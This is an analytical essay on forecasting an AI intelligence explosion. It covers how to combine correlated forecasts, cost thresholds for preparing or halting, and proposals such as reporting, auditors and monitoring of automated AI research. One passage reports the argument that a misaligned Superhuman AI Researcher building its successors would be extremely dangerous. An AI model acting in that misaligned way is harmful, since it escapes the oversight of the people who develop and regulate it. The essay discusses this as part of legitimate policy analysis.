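Academic AI researchers know the technical subject, but many see new models only when the public does. Their recent forecasts for mathematics were off by decades. They did better in 2016, when 352 AI scientists estimated when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the estimates were about right overall. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out across 32 milestones, which can't happen when the forecast is about a single event like an intelligence explosion.

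In the tournament, a typical member of the public was less accurate than about 97% of the experts and superforecasters, even though the public participants were an educated sample. The public's early dates for human-level AI now look more accurate than the experts' dates, but a vague expectation can be right without making the public's next forecast much more reliable.

### Ten forecasters and one report

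Suppose someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as it is otherwise. The odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, so the probability should rise to 43%. Now suppose this person hasn't read the report but hears from ten forecasters who have, and who all moved from 20% to 43%. The person should still end up at 43%, because all ten forecasters relied on the same report and would share any error in it. Treating each forecaster as new evidence would wrongly multiply the odds by three ten times, giving about 15,000 to 1, or near certainty.

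Most real forecasters share some evidence and have some of their own. If their errors are of similar size, n forecasters are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors.

| Correlation between errors | Ten forecasters are worth | A hundred forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
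| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5 between forecasters, asking 90 more people adds almost nothing, and a single forecaster with a separate source of evidence would be more useful.

Lifland and colleagues, Cotra and Patel all relied on METR's report on Anthropic in November. Their agreement is some evidence that they read the report correctly, since they are careful readers and could have found a flaw, but it can't confirm measurements that none of them could check.

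Sometimes the overlap is harder to see. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* doubted the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. Todd cited an estimate of about 1.6 by Ryan Greenblatt and added that the AI Futures team had told him they had a similar figure. The two figures may share a source. In August, Lifland, of the AI Futures team, and colleagues listed a private estimate of 1.7 by Greenblatt, along with the Anthropic survey, among the evidence behind Kokotajlo's own figure. If the team's earlier figure also drew on Greenblatt's, it was not a fully independent check.

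The historical data have the same weakness. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the individual forecasts in a well-known collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists in the 1990s, and interviews that one person conducted in 2011 and 2012.

### Ways to combine the estimates

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation, so combining estimates is usually better than relying on one forecaster. The method of combining them can change the result a lot. Suppose three forecasters give an explosion chances of 2%, 10% and 60%. The ordinary average is 24% and the median is 10%. Another method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 13%.

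Averaging the odds makes sense if each forecaster has different information that should count. The ordinary average is better if one of them has the right model of AI progress and nobody knows which. The odds method is also very sensitive to extreme answers. If the lowest forecaster says 0.01% instead of 2%, the result falls from 13% to 2.5%, while the ordinary average barely changes. So someone who gives a tiny probability without much thought can outweigh two people who thought carefully.

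Giving more weight to forecasters with better records may change the combined estimate little. With equal weights, the medians from METR's 2025 survey (20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters) average 14%. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI's actual achievements about 2.5 times as much probability as superforecasters did. Weighting the survey's experts by that ratio gives 17%, and a weight of 65 to 1 gives 20%. The tournament's forecasters were also different people from the survey's, and its AI questions weren't about feedback.

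Weights matter more when insiders disagree. If we take Kokotajlo's estimate for a software-driven explosion as 50% and Erdil's as 15%, the weighted average is 40% when Kokotajlo gets 2.5 times Erdil's weight and 25% when Erdil gets 2.5 times Kokotajlo's. Neither has a track record of forecasting feedback in AI development that could justify giving him the larger weight.

Asking forecasters what would change their minds is often more informative than averaging their answers. Suppose a forecaster who is now at 20% says that a finding of a tripled pace at Anthropic next year would raise their estimate to 35%, and gives that finding a 50% chance. Its absence should then lower the estimate to 5%, since the two possible estimates have to average 20%. Forecasters who would raise their estimate after the finding but not lower it in its absence are inconsistent. If two people would move by the same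 amount after any result they can think of, no upcoming evidence will narrow the gap between their estimates, so their disagreement must come from their starting assumptions.

Todd's earlier article is a good example of naming the evidence in advance. He said he would watch whether the next major models beat the trend, whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing as fast, and whether the price of renting AI chips kept rising. That price had usually fallen by about 30% a year but had just risen 30% in four months. It is useful as a separate source because it comes from a market, not from Anthropic's staff or METR. However, it could also rise because customers want more AI, with no change in the pace of research.

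Readers can also combine forecasts one factor at a time. Insiders have the best evidence on automation, and superforecasters have the most relevant record on interruptions. On feedback, no group has earned much more trust than the others. But the factors depend on each other. Superforecasters would have to estimate the chance of a treaty or a war in a world where AI had already taken over AI research, and they built their record on very different cases.

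## What a given probability justifies doing

Someone who has weighed all these forecasts may still not know whether the chance of an intelligence explosion within a few years is 10% or 50%, but some decisions don't depend on the answer. Whether a measure is worth taking depends on how much money and effort it requires, how much harm it would prevent and how likely that harm is. A measure that requires little money and effort can be worth taking at any probability between 10% and 50%.

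### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an intelligence explosion would cost an unprepared country $2 trillion, and that a $20 billion programme of preparation would halve the damage. The programme would save $1 trillion if an explosion came and waste $20 billion if none did.

| Chance of an explosion | Expected cost without preparing | Expected cost with preparing |
|---|---|---|
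| 1% | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| 2% | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| 10% | $200 billion | $120 billion |
| 50% | $1,000 billion | $520 billion |

Preparing becomes worthwhile above 2%. In general, a measure passes when

p > C ÷ (e × L)

Here p is the probability of an explosion, C is the cost of the measure, L is the loss without it, and e is the fraction of that loss the measure prevents. A forecaster at 10% and another at 50% disagree about how much the programme is worth, but both should support it.

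The other inputs can matter as much as p. If the programme prevented only a twentieth of the damage, the threshold would be 20%, and the two forecasters would disagree after all. The size of the loss is also uncertain. GovAI's September white paper acknowledges that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time.

Some people would replace the $2 trillion with human extinction. L then becomes so large that almost any cost is justified at almost any probability, even for two measures that contradict each other. In that case, it makes more sense to compare how much each measure would raise or lower the risk.

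A government deciding whether to slow AI down should also use a probability that assumes nobody slows it down. The earlier forecaster gives an explosion a 60% chance on that assumption, but only 40% overall because a slowdown might prevent it. A government that used the 40% would underestimate the risk of not acting, because that figure already includes the chance that it acts.

### Why a halt needs a stronger case

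If halting AI development would prevent the whole $2 trillion loss but cost $600 billion in delayed medicines, products and growth, the threshold is 30%. The forecaster at 50% should then support a halt, and the one at 10% should oppose it.

A halt can also fail. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that chips and better software would pile up during a long slowdown, so more companies and countries could set off a very fast explosion. One secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and fear of that would tempt others to go first. Suppose the halt has a 40% chance of breaking down, and a breakdown would make the damage from an explosion 50% worse. The threshold then rises from 30% to 75%. It rises only to 50% for someone who thinks the damage would be about as bad as possible even without a breakdown, because a breakdown can't make it much worse. Forethought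 also considers the problem a minor drawback for people who are very pessimistic about the default path.

Governments could instead prepare to halt development but wait for evidence before doing so. In this example, a halt again always holds, and the country spends $10 billion on a monitoring system. The system raises an alarm in 90% of cases where an explosion is coming and 20% of cases where one isn't, and the country halts development only after an alarm. The table gives expected costs in billions of dollars.

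| Chance of an explosion | Never halt | Halt now | Halt after an alarm | Halt after an alarm, if half the true alarms come too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 600 | 192 | 282 |
| 30% | 600 | 600 | 316 | 586 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 600 | 440 | 890 |

If the alarms come in time, waiting leads to the smallest loss in every row, though only by a narrow margin at 10%. If half of them come too late, a forecaster who puts the probability at 10% should favour never halting, and one who puts it at 50% should favour halting now. Much of the disagreement about a halt is therefore about how much warning there would be, and Britain's AI Security Institute thinks there may be little.

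### What the white paper proposes

The white paper recommends that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Forethought's paper on preparing for an explosion illustrates this by replaying the last century at ten times the speed. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Institutions can be slow even in an emergency. US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they have to give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

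The first group of proposals would give governments more information about the companies' research. Developers would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they oversee AI in high-stakes research decisions, and what goes wrong. They would also report how they divide research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Economists need those spending figures to estimate the returns to research effort, so reporting could narrow the disagreement about feedback as well as reveal an explosion already under way. A stronger version would place auditors inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants.

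The second group would give governments ways to slow or stop automated research. They could require good monitoring before a company expands it, keep some of it on networks with no outside connection, and arrange with data centres to pause particular jobs. They could also develop tools to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement. The paper also suggests sharing incident reports and running war games to make war less likely.

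GovAI's summary adds the option of limiting how fast AI capabilities can grow, which could be much less burdensome than a halt. If governments set the limit at five times the old pace, it would impose little burden beyond inspections unless an explosion began. A limit of twice the old pace might already constrain Anthropic.

The third group prepares society for the effects, with emergency plans, AI tools that help citizens detect unlawful uses of AI, and better medical defences against engineered diseases.

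The thresholds below are rough judgements based on the worked example, not figures from the white paper. The last row is the AI Futures Project's proposal.

| Measure | Cost if no explosion comes | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical defences | Possibly billions, but they also help against ordinary pandemics | Possibly none |
| Reporting, emergency plans and war games | Staff time and some risk of leaks | About 1% |
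| Auditors inside companies; tools to verify agreements | Salaries, research funding and a greater risk of leaks | A few per cent |
| Power to pause particular research; a high speed limit | Inspections and a risk of abuse | 5% or so |
| Isolated networks for automated research | Slower everyday research | 5–15% |
| A pause across the industry, then an international deal | Years of delayed benefits | 30% or more, unless the expected harm is extreme |

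Most of these measures are justified at 10%, and raising the estimate to 50% changes the answer only for the last row and perhaps the one above it. The abuse problem remains at higher probabilities. The white paper warns that a government with badly designed powers could slow every company except one it favours. Legislators have a better chance of preventing this if they write the rules before an emergency.

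A person can support strict rules while thinking an explosion unlikely. Narayanan expects AI research to retain a human bottleneck, which he thinks helps people stay in control. Fully closed-loop self-improvement would remove that bottleneck, and he considers regulating it more important and more practical than limiting computing power. If he is right that companies are nowhere near closing the loop, a rule against doing so would barely restrict their current work.

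### The call for a pause

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially. They want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. They argue that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They add that China could probably steal the method for training such a model, and perhaps the model itself.

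The agreement they have in mind is "Plan A", from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but can't prevent it.

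The update forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027. If it also predicts that an explosion will follow, its estimate exceeds the 30% threshold for a halt that holds, but not necessarily the 75% threshold for one that might break down and make things worse. The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks the default path is. Someone who accepts the 2027 date could reject a pause because they expect alignment to go well, while someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 10% could support a pause because they expect an explosion to kill everyone.

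Kokotajlo thinks a slowdown would hold back the economy less than it might seem. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that GDP could still double every year under Plan A. But growth that fast depends on AI being about as powerful as he expects. People who doubt an explosion will often doubt it too, and to them a pause mostly means waiting longer for ordinary improvements.

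Timewell reports that the group gives Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. That is no reason to stop arguing for it, since arguing takes little effort, but a government offered only part of Plan A would need to assess that part separately. For instance, a pause that covered only American companies would have much of the full plan's downside and might do little about China.

The employees' letter of July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calls only for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, and doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. This is close to the policy of waiting for an alarm, and someone who puts the probability at 10% can support it. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warns, though, that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

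### False alarms and forecasts that can't fail

With the monitoring system in the example and a 10% chance of an explosion, two-thirds of alarms would be false, and each false alarm would cost $600 billion. After one or two false alarms, the public might reject another halt, even if the next alarm was real. Real measurements would also be hard to interpret. With a range as wide as METR's for Anthropic, an alarm set to go off when the pace doubles could easily go off by mistake or fail to go off when it should.

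Governments can reduce this harm by making the first response small. After an alarm, they might send in more auditors or pause one company's largest automated experiments for a month, and do more only if a second signal came from a different source. This would delay a full response, which would be a serious problem if the explosion took only a few months.

Critics also worry about policy based on forecasts that no evidence can refute. If there is no explosion in 2027, forecasters can move the date to 2029. People can also read the same evidence differently. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see AI tools in research as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others compare them to spreadsheets replacing paper.

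The criticism is only partly fair to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts detailed enough to be proved wrong. Its model badly missed METR's November estimate, and the group admitted this. But that error led the group to expect an explosion sooner, and critics can reasonably ask what result would make it expect one later.

A government can act before it knows whether an intelligence explosion is coming by giving expensive rules an expiry date. For example, a requirement to isolate automated research could lapse after three years unless reported progress had passed a stated speed. Cheap measures have less need for an expiry date, because they are worth taking even if the forecasters' estimates are several times too high.

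### Whether the explosion is the right question

Smith thinks the intelligence explosion may be the wrong way to frame AI safety, and he ranks biological danger first. In *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), he describes the human body as having vulnerabilities, like computer code. Natural germs exploit them by accident, but people could use AI to exploit them on purpose, and he thinks plenty of people would be willing to try. This would require a capable model and a malicious person, but not an intelligence explosion, so a government that focused only on self-improving AI could miss the danger.

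Smith's point holds for medical defences, which are worth having whatever the chance of an explosion. But an explosion would change how much time there is to build them. The white paper notes that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while vaccines have to be manufactured and given to people one at a time. The chance of an explosion also matters a great deal in deciding on a pause, and Smith's biological example doesn't remove the need to make that decision.

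Others would rather make society resilient in general than plan for one disputed event. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five futures, from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress) to an intelligence explosion, and suggests testing policies against all of them. A strategy from the research organisation RAND, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, similarly recommends that the US spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go.

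This approach has the advantage of not requiring anyone to agree on a probability. It also overlaps with the white paper, since RAND's list includes emergency plans and tools for verifying agreements, alongside broader aims such as helping citizens understand AI. But a policy that does fairly well in all five futures may do too little in the fastest one, and much of general resilience deals with harm that has already spread beyond the company. More hospital beds would help in any pandemic, but they wouldn't reveal or slow a jump in a company's research from two to ten times its old pace.
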